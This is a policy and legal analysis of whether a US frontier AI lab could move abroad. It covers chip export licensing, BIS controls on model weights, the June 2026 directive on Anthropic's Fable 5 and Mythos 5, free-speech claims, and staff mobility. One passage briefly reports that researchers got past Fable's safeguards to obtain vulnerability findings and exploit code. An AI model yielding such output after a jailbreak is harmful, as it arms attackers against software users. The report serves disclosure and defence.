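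A lab that left would also lose its licence exemption in the countries already listed. For example, an American lab can install chips in Malaysia today without a licence, but a London lab cannot. A lab that moved its headquarters to London and planned to rely on cheaper sites in South-East Asia would have to apply for permission to equip them. Norway would suit it better because the country has neither a licence requirement nor a diversion listing.

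The legal answer is simplest for Abu Dhabi. The Emirates are in group D:4 and the exemption covers only the five added countries, so a lab needs a licence to put advanced chips there whether it is American or Emirati. After a move, BIS would be deciding whether to supply a company that had just left American control, and it could refuse, delay or attach conditions about security and ownership.

A lab's change of nationality would matter most in Singapore. An American lab can now equip a large site there without a licence, but if it moved both its headquarters and its ultimate parent to Singapore, its next shipment would need one. The corporate structure could be decisive, because BIS's summary exempts a company if either its headquarters or its ultimate parent is American. A Singapore subsidiary of an American parent keeps the exemption. Read literally, the summary might also exempt a company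 run from San Francisco under a Singaporean parent, though BIS could well dispute where that company's headquarters really is. An American lab can therefore move much of its business abroad and keep the exemption, but it would lose the exemption by taking the step that would free it from US government control.

The rules are less clear for chips that were already in Singapore when the parent changed. The EAR treat a change of end user or end use within a country as a transfer, and lawyers could argue over whether the same subsidiary becomes a new end user because someone else owns its parent. The lab would need a licence for replacements and upgrades either way, because those would be new shipments.

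A departed lab might also rent chips from an American cloud company with a data centre in Singapore. The cloud company could import the chips under its own exemption, since it would be the American recipient. This would solve the licensing problem but leave the lab dependent on an American company.

Singapore's government seems unlikely to help a lab get around the rule. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that the government was discussing the details with US officials and said it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws.

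### How Washington could restrict a lab in London or Paris

The Secretary's power to add countries is the broadest tool. If the Secretary added France, every buyer there without an American headquarters or parent would need a licence, including French cloud companies, universities and the AI company Mistral. American firms could keep equipping their French data centres, subject to reporting, so US chipmakers would lose fewer sales than under a general ban. But France would object strongly to a measure that hit its whole AI industry to reach one company. BIS would also have to argue that France was a diversion risk.

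An is-informed letter would be much narrower. BIS could tell Nvidia, Google and a few other suppliers that they now needed a licence to sell to the lab. It would have to base the letter on one of the concerns in the EAR, such as a risk of military use. A British AI company would not fit these concerns neatly, but BIS would decide whether it fit. Because the foreign direct product rule applies worldwide, such letters could cover chips from Taiwan as well as those shipped from the United States.

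BIS could also put the lab on the Entity List, and suppliers worldwide would then need a licence to sell to it. The list is for foreign parties, so a lab that reincorporated abroad could be added to it. To list a company, the government has to find that the company is involved in, or risks becoming involved in, activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. An administration that believed a strategically important lab had defected could probably convince itself that the lab met this test.

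The lab would have trouble challenging any of these steps in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind most of the EAR, exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. The lab could still bring constitutional claims, but its suppliers would be obeying the order while the courts considered them.

BIS can also act much faster than a lab can build. It made the November rule public on the 16th and brought it into force on the 19th, and a 60-day public comment period followed. Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period. Anthropic contracts for computing power 12 to 18 months ahead, so BIS could change the rules several times between a lab's order and delivery.

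A lab could still buy chips that require an export licence if the United States granted one. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* describes a January 2026 rule under which BIS considers some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. If Washington would license those sales, it might also license chips to a lab in an allied country, perhaps in return for promises about security or about who may use the models. But the lab would have to negotiate with the government it had left, and do so again for each new generation of chips.

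A lab cut off from its suppliers could keep using the chips it already had, but it would gradually fall behind. If world AI compute kept growing at its recent pace, the lab's share would drop below a tenth of its starting level after two years without new chips. Buying through intermediaries, as some Chinese customers have done, would not make up much of the difference, because a gigawatt site needs hundreds of thousands of chips at a single, well-known address.

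### The 2025 rule that would have kept half the compute at home

From January 2025 until November 2026, the written rules were much stricter than the ones BIS enforced. BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. It required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world, with exceptions. It gave a small group of close allies nearly free access, gave arms-embargoed countries almost none, and limited how much computing power the more than 120 countries in between could import.

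Large data-centre companies could avoid applying for each site separately by becoming "validated end users". *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a universal authorisation, which let them build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. Other eligible companies could get a national authorisation for specified places. An American company with the universal authorisation had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

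That condition would have been a serious obstacle to leaving. A lab with 5 gigawatts, roughly what Anthropic expects to have at the end of 2026, could have placed no more than 2.5 of them abroad under the authorisation. If it moved its machines before its legal home, it would have broken the condition halfway through. It could have applied for individual licences instead, but BIS would have had to approve the move site by site. The choice of host would have mattered, as it does now, because Britain and France were among the favoured allies and Singapore and the Emirates were not.

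The rule never had this effect. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. The November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it, including its controls on model weights. No current export rule requires an American lab to keep a set share of its computing power in the United States.

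The episode shows that BIS has once drafted a home-compute requirement, as a condition of an authorisation that companies wanted. A future administration worried about labs leaving could revive that condition without prohibiting anyone from moving.

### Renting machines inside the United States

A lab that had just left would probably want to rent American data centres, at least until its own were ready. The export rules give Washington little power over this. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. If a London lab trained a model on Amazon's machines in Indiana, the chips would stay in Indiana, so nobody would have exported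 them.

Wiley's lawyers think the November rule narrows this position substantially without overturning it. BIS still regulates the shipment of chips, but has added a condition about who will use them remotely. Its summary describes a control on overseas data centres, which leaves a large gap for those in the United States. In June 2026 two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, complained that Chinese customers could use US-based cloud providers to rent the same chips they were not allowed to buy, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Their Cloud Security Act, as IANS describes it, would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department but would not forbid anyone to rent the chips.

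The Remote Access Security Act would go further by amending the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could require a licence for using a controlled chip over a network, as it already can for shipping one. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but there is no sign that it has become law. In June, Gottheimer and Moolenaar were still describing remote rental as a loophole. In November, BIS was still tying its new control to the movement of chips, which suggests that it could not yet regulate remote access directly.

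Even if Congress passed the act, it might not affect a lab in London or Paris. Its supporters want to stop China and other adversaries from renting chips they cannot buy. If the act covered only customers from those countries, a British or French lab could still rent American machines. BIS could use it to cut that lab off if it covered all foreign customers.

Leicht may be right that the administration can already control a foreign company's access to American machines, but ordinary chip licensing is not an obvious way to do it. The president could use emergency economic powers, or officials could pressure the cloud companies, which all sell to the federal government and have little reason to defend a customer that has left the country. Some suppliers could comply without breaking a contract, such as SpaceX, which has a short notice period.

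## Could the model weights legally leave?

The weights are physically the easiest part of a lab to move. Labs don't disclose the size of their best models, but suppose one has 5 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), each stored in one byte. The file would be 5 terabytes, or 40 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send it in about 67 minutes.

The barrier is therefore legal. As of early December 2026, no published US export rule requires a lab to get a licence before sending its weights to an ally such as Britain. But the Commerce Department can send a single company a letter requiring it to get a licence, with immediate effect, as it did with Anthropic in June. A company that ignores such a letter risks civil and criminal penalties. Whether the weights can legally leave therefore depends more on how the government reacts when it learns of the plan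 than on the existing rules.

### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

Most export controls are based on a list. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 3A090 for advanced chips, and licence requirements set by BIS. Technology that is subject to the EAR but not on the list can usually leave the country without a licence, unless it is destined for an embargoed country, a blacklisted recipient or a prohibited use.

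The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export-control entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. The entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A closed-weight model, such as Claude, is one whose developer has not published the weights. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models, reexport them or transfer them within a foreign country, according to GAO, Congress's audit office.

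The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights, which let it claim authority over some models trained outside the United States. It told American cloud companies to watch for diversion when they trained an advanced model for a foreign company's US subsidiary and then handed over the weights. A lab that reincorporated abroad but kept renting computing power from Amazon through an American subsidiary would have had the same structure, although the warning in BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* depended on where the parent company had its headquarters.

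In May 2025 the government said it would not enforce the rule that contained 4E091, the entry covering model weights. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies then had to decide for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring the entry. It stayed in the printed regulations until BIS removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

The Commerce Department said it dropped the rule because the rule "would have stifled American innovation", as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The department was objecting to the policy, not conceding that it lacks authority over weights, so BIS could write a new entry. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests a quick way to do this. Once BIS had decided which technical features of a model concerned it, it could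 publish a control under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items with no permanent entry yet.

### Control by letter

BIS can control an item without listing it by sending an is-informed letter, as it did to Nvidia in 2022. Just Security notes that before June 2026 the Commerce Department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

BIS can send a letter with very little procedure. It doesn't have to propose a rule and invite comments, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives this as the reason for using letters. It also doesn't need the agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that Anthropic's letter had not gone through such a review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). By then,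 BIS had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) warns that when the government imposes controls by letter, it can change or reverse them at short notice. The letters are also confidential, so outsiders can't be sure which labs have received one. In June, four House members from both parties asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether he had sent similar letters to other AI developers or planned to (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

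### The directive of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and was meant for the general public. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They had found a way around Fable's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon, whose report helped to prompt the directive, is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power.

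The two sides gave different accounts of the next three days. An administration official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method was narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later found that every model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). For a lab thinking of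 leaving, the speed with which a technical disagreement became an export control matters more than who was right.

Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, and the company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. He relied on two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. The other was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China and Russia.

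The licence requirement covered far more than those countries. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026) lists four kinds of transaction:

- sending or taking either model out of the United States in any manner
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States

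The first item on the list would have stopped a relocation, though commentators paid most attention to customers. If Anthropic had planned to move to London that week, it could not have taken its two newest models without a licence. The requirement was to last until Lutnick sent another letter.

The last item rests on the deemed-export rule. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and green-card holders are not foreign persons. If BIS has put export controls on a model's weights, an American lab that gives a Canadian engineer on a work visa access to them in San Francisco is treated as exporting them to Canada. The directive expressly covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so it barred them from the company's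 newest products. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that this could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

Reuters reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The four House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had of a military-intelligence risk, and whether other developers' models, including ones anyone could download, had the same capability. They also asked whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 sets out for emerging technologies.

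### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly relaxed the controls two weeks later. In a second letter, dated 26 June, he allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex and to their foreign employees. Mayer Brown describe the organisations as US ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos. Fable 5 stayed under the full licence requirement, even though it was the version with the stronger safeguards. That makes some sense if the aim was to limit how many people had access, since Fable went to the public, while Mythos went to a short list of approved users.

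Lutnick reserved the right to revise the licence requirements if circumstances changed and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In exchange, the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

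Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stopped harmless coding work more often. It promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to help test them, and a significant amount of computing power for testing. It also promised to set up teams for joint research.

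The episode has made later government requests harder to refuse. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers let officials examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. At the July hearing, a congressman asked what would happen if the next lab didn't volunteer. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". According to press reports cited by HSF Kramer, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the administration's request.

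### Using a model and taking a copy

Much of the legal criticism concerned whether Anthropic exports anything when an ordinary customer in Toronto, for example, asks Fable a question and gets an answer.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it probably isn't. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable customers send prompts and get replies, but never see the weights, architecture or source code.

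BIS's past advice on cloud computing supports this reading, as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on the agency's website in June. The House of Representatives seems to have agreed that BIS lacked power over remote use, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

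The government has two possible replies. One relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. The government could argue that if enough use of a model lets someone copy its abilities, then use amounts to release. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs object code, which they mostly can't. With a lot of work, an expert can turn object code back into something like the source. The deemed-export rule still expressly excludes object code, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

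Rozenshtein raises the other reply, that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The EAR already cover certain equipment and software for cyberattacks, as well as information needed to develop or use them, so an answer that contained a working attack might count. But Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer, and Mayer Brown observe that it did not identify any controlled item that the models were needed to make or use.

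The customers' arguments would be of little use to a lab that wanted to move its weights abroad. BIS's cloud opinions apply when no technology changes hands, but a lab that copies its weights from Texas to Norway is sending the technology itself. This is why Rozenshtein calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls. Even the Harvard Law Review essay, which doubts that Commerce could restrict customers, accepts that giving someone access to the weights is probably a release. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* argues that export controls are poorly suited to a continuously available online service because lawmakers built them around discrete transfers of an identifiable item. Sending the weights to another country would be that kind of transfer.

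Treating weights as object code wouldn't help a departing lab either, because sending object code to another country is still an export. The two are similar in that computers run them and people can't read them. If a court accepted the comparison, a lab could perhaps show its weights to a foreign employee in San Francisco without making a deemed export, but that exclusion applies only to releases inside the United States.

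Reincorporating abroad could create a new export-control problem. The Export Administration Regulations define a foreign person to include companies incorporated outside the United States. If Anthropic became a British company while its weights stayed on a server in Indiana, giving the new parent access to them might count as an export even though the file had not moved. The Bureau of Industry and Security would first have to place export controls on the weights, but it could do that by letter on the day the company announced its plan.

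The June directive applied to transfers between and within foreign countries, so copies already stored in foreign data centres would still have been controlled. A lab with a copy on a rented American machine in Dublin would have needed a licence to send it to its own site in Paris, and probably to hand it to a new owner in Ireland.

The June case is therefore a stronger precedent against relocation than against serving foreign customers. Commerce had to stretch the meaning of "export" to restrict people who only used the models. To stop a lab from taking its weights abroad, it could send much the same letter and rely on the word's ordinary meaning.

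The law is less clear for models that a lab trains after it has moved. The foreign direct product rule for weights applied to category 4E091, which BIS has abolished. To control a new model trained abroad, BIS would have to show that the weights were subject to the EAR on some other basis, or write a new rule. The lab would still need chips, and BIS's power over those is much better established.

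### What a departing lab could still argue

A lab could challenge the grounds for a letter without disputing that moving weights is an export. Section 744.22 deals with military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, and a lab's own data centre in London appears to involve neither military intelligence nor those countries. The government would probably answer that weights outside the United States are easier for Chinese or Russian spies to steal. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the military-intelligence concern, given what Anthropic's models could reportedly do in a cyberattack, but knew of no precedent for using it to justify a worldwide licence requirement.

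Commerce's emerging-technology power has a procedural weakness. The House members' questions imply that section 4817 requires interagency review and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. If so, a letter sent within three days of a model's release looks irregular, and a relocating lab could make the same complaint. But a court might not hear it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the usual judicial review. Even if the lab won, Commerce could then follow the procedure.

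Section 734.7 of the EAR also makes an exception for published material, so the regulations do not apply to software that its developer has made widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay calls this a plausible defence for Anthropic, but it seems weak for a closed model. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable, but none of them could download it, so Anthropic had made a service widely available rather than the software itself.

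A developer that published its weights would be in a much better position to claim the exception, but it would also give its main asset to every competitor. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of its weights once they are public. The exception is therefore of little use to a lab that wants to move abroad and keep selling access to its models.

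### Are model weights speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, and software developers have used it to challenge export controls. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to share its source code or the paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won. On appeal, a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, and that the First Amendment therefore protected the code.

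That opinion has no legal force today. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the State Department then settled, letting Bernstein post his work. But other courts followed its reasoning. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another case about encryption exports, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that the First Amendment applied to a program for unlocking DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing the program. A court could therefore accept that a lab's weights are speech and still uphold restrictions on exporting them.

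EFF, a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, applied the principle that "code is speech" to the June controls. It argued that restricting access to AI models raises the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption, and that export controls are especially open to abuse when the government imposes them without clear standards. *The Once and Future Fable 5* is more sceptical, accepting that code is speech but noting that the government already regulates many things that are speech.

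Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the First Amendment protection courts gave source code in the encryption cases doesn't extend to weights. In his view, those cases protected source code because people write it for other people to read as well as for machines to run. Weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret by looking at them, and their main use is to make a computer do something. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, in which handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

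Rozenshtein allows some exceptions. A ban on distributing weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, and somebody might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections.

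Even if courts came to treat published weights as speech, a relocating lab would struggle to argue that its transfer was speech. Bernstein wanted to share his work with other scientists, whereas a lab moving weights between its own servers is not trying to communicate with anyone and normally wants to keep the file secret.

The lab might do better to argue that the government was punishing it for its opinions, a claim that wouldn't depend on whether weights were speech. EFF made this argument about the Pentagon's sanctions on Anthropic, calling them retaliation for the company's public refusal to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The lab would need evidence of the motive, and officials sometimes supply it. When the June directive came out, Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated and wrote that it showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic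 out.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

The best chance of a court decision came from a lawsuit by a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada. The company had built its platform on Fable 5 and lost access along with everyone else. On 23 June it sued in federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the directive and signalling that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

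Legion claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, the emergency powers statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. It argued that remote use of a model was not a release, and that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which IEEPA protects from some controls.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so no judge ruled on these arguments. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A win for Legion might not have helped a departing lab much, because a court could have ruled that using Fable was not an export and left open what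 happens when a company ships the weights.

Anthropic negotiated over the directive and never challenged it in court. HSF Kramer suggests that other companies in its position may also get faster and better results by cooperating than by litigating. Negotiation worked for Anthropic, which wanted to keep selling its models from the United States and could offer the government early access, staff and computing power in return. A lab trying to escape the government's control would find those terms much harder to offer, because each would tie it more closely to Washington.

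## Could the staff leave and rebuild the lab?

Suppose a lab's researchers resigned and moved to London, while its weights, code, data and machines stayed in the United States. The company could keep selling its existing models but would struggle to build the next one. The researchers would know how to build a frontier model but wouldn't have the machines, code or data to do it. The US government has much less power over researchers than over chips or weights.

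### The right to leave

An American who quits a lab can ordinarily leave the country immediately. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court treated the right to travel as part of the liberty the Constitution protects. It ruled that the State Department could not refuse passports over people's political beliefs, because Congress had not authorised that.

The government can limit the right to travel abroad when national security is at stake. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer living in West Germany, campaigned to expose the agency's undercover staff, and in 1979 the Secretary of State revoked his passport. The Supreme Court upheld the decision in *Haig v. Agee* (1981). It accepted a regulation that allows revocation when a citizen's activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security or foreign policy, and it held that a prompt hearing after the revocation was enough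 to satisfy due process.

An administration could try the same regulation on a lab's founders, since citizens generally need a valid passport to leave. But Agee had put intelligence officers in danger, and an engineer training a commercial model in London would have a much better defence. The department would also have to make a case against each person, which is practical for ten founders but not for a thousand engineers. Revoking the passport of someone already abroad makes travel difficult but doesn't bring them home. The department revoked Edward Snowden's in 2013, after he leaked National Security Agency files, and he has stayed in Russia since.

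Foreign employees have their own passports, but US immigration officers can stop a foreign national from leaving if they believe the person will disclose national-defence information. In 1950 officials used an earlier version of this power on Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech. They kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave during negotiations over captured American airmen. He went on to lead China's missile programme. There is no known case involving an AI researcher. China has restricted foreign travel by some AI staff, but the United States has no comparable practice.

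### Working for a foreign lab

Some US export rules apply to Americans even when they work abroad. Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations requires "US persons" (citizens, green-card holders and anyone physically in the United States) to get a licence before supporting certain activities, and taking a job can count as support. These activities include work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and military intelligence for certain countries. In October 2022 the Commerce Department added the production of advanced chips in China, and within days companies had pulled American engineers off that work.

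Training a commercial model in Paris is not one of these activities. BIS warned in May 2025 that Americans might need a licence to help train AI models, but only if they knew that a company based in a country such as China would use the models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS would have trouble extending the rule to all AI work in allied countries, because the Export Control Reform Act limits its power over US persons to activities involving a short list of weapons or foreign military, security and intelligence services. An American would therefore face less legal risk at a new lab that sold to British banks than at one that sold to British intelligence services. Separate arms-export rules can also require Americans to get approval to help foreigners develop weapons.

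Even these rules would not cover many lab employees. For example, an Indian engineer on a temporary work visa stops being a US person when she moves to Toronto.

### Memory and trade secrets

Former employees can use their general skills anywhere, but not their old employer's secrets, even those they have only memorised. A company can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act. Prosecutors can use the Economic Espionage Act, which allows up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the theft was meant to benefit a foreign government. Both laws can apply to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen or green-card holder, or did part of it in the United States.

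It is much easier to prove that someone copied a company's files than to prove what they remembered. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while building a business in China. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a judge cannot forbid a person to take a job, or restrict it merely because of what the person knows. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. According to jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, this is why researchers can switch labs at will.

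Trade-secret law protects the company rather than the state. A lab's directors could therefore let the staff rebuild it abroad by declining to sue or by licensing the know-how, though shareholders might then sue the directors. The staff would be worse off if they were fleeing a government takeover, because the lab's new managers would control its lawyers and its email archive. Senior staff who recruited colleagues for the new venture before resigning could also be liable for breaching their duty of loyalty.

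BIS could close some of this gap with a new control on the technology for training models, which would restrict what researchers could tell foreign colleagues. But BIS would have to distinguish controlled methods from published research and ordinary skill, which is much harder than naming two models in a letter.

### Who would have to move

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and has since reached 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), so at least four-fifths of its present staff have been there for less than two years. A lab can evidently absorb thousands of newcomers and stay at the frontier, so most of its employees are probably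 replaceable. But jhallard thinks a handful of specific researchers can determine whether a lab is at the frontier or merely average.

Neither company publishes how many of its staff were born abroad or depend on visas. Anthropic's prospectus omits this figure even in its warning about immigration measures against its personnel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026). The best substitute is data on the people the labs recruit. Fry and Glennon (2025), in *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent*, followed 1,757 AI graduates of top American doctoral programmes. Over half were immigrants, judging by where they took their first degree, and the immigrants were more likely than Americans to join leading AI companies. When Meta launched its Superintelligence Lab in 2025, all 11 top scientists it hired were immigrants.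 Of the 42 American companies on Forbes' 2025 list of 50 leading AI start-ups, 25 had an immigrant founder, according to IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration*.

Researchers born abroad aren't necessarily willing to go back. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, after six years of visa trouble, espionage accusations and rising pay in China, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. The sample is small and covers only one nationality, but it records what researchers did rather than what they said they would do.

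There seems to be no survey of whether lab staff would emigrate with their employer. When the journal Nature polled its readers in March 2025, about three-quarters of the roughly 1,600 respondents in the United States said they were considering leaving the country. But these scientists chose whether to respond, few are likely to have worked at frontier labs, and people who consider moving may not move.

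Visa rules could either keep staff in America or push them to leave. Someone whose employer sponsors their visa loses the right to stay soon after resigning, so leaving for a risky venture abroad may mean giving up the chance to live in America. Some Chinese researchers are already wary of travelling because they fear officials won't let them back in, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025). jhallard suggests that the government could speed up renewals for staff at cooperative labs and tighten the rules for others. That might keep people from following a departing lab, but cancelling their visas would force them to leave the country.

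The administration made foreign staff more expensive to hire in September 2025, when it introduced a $100,000 fee for certain petitions for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a judge struck the fee down in June 2026, and that the government has appealed and proposed a separate fee of $103,265. If such fees survive, they would make it easier for a lab abroad to recruit new graduates. They would help less with recruiting the experienced people it would need first, because many of them already have permanent residence or citizenship.

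The labs' own foreign offices are an obvious place for staff to go, but they are still small, except at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters and much of its research staff in London. In 2026 Anthropic took London space for 800 people, about four times its staff there, according to The Next Web's *US AI giants are colonising London, and squeezing its startups*. That suggests it had about 200 people there, or 4 per cent of the company. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, mostly in salaries and share awards, its accounts show (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). At that rate, 200 researchers would cost about £470 million a year. A new company could pay much of that in its own shares, but only if staff preferred them to Anthropic shares, which they can sell on Nasdaq.

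### How much can people carry in their heads?

Redwood Research argues that the expertise staff remember is probably not enough to compete with labs that stayed in the United States. Those labs would still have their weights, code and computing power. Redwood adds that taking the weights too would be hard to hide, because a very capable model from a company that hadn't done a long training run would look suspicious.

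jhallard gives much more weight to the people, because nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model and labs make large bets with little evidence. A government could seize the code and install a new chief executive, but "you can't force a researcher to show up and sprint 80 hours a week". jhallard imagines a lab under government compulsion in which staff stop working late and write documents to protect themselves. A job the government has ordered takes twice as long as usual. Then three or four essential people resign within a month, and each departure forces a reorganisation that slows everyone else.

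These two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Redwood Research asks whether the people who leave could build a competitive lab, while jhallard mainly asks whether the lab they left could stay competitive. A mass resignation might ruin the American lab without creating another one in London.

Parts of jhallard's essay support Redwood Research's view. A leading lab learns from how customers use its products, uses its revenue to attract investors, and uses its own models to write software faster. Researchers starting again in London would have none of these advantages. They could rent a rival's model to write their code, but the rival could refuse them access. jhallard cites reports that staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, relied on Claude for programming until Anthropic cut them off.

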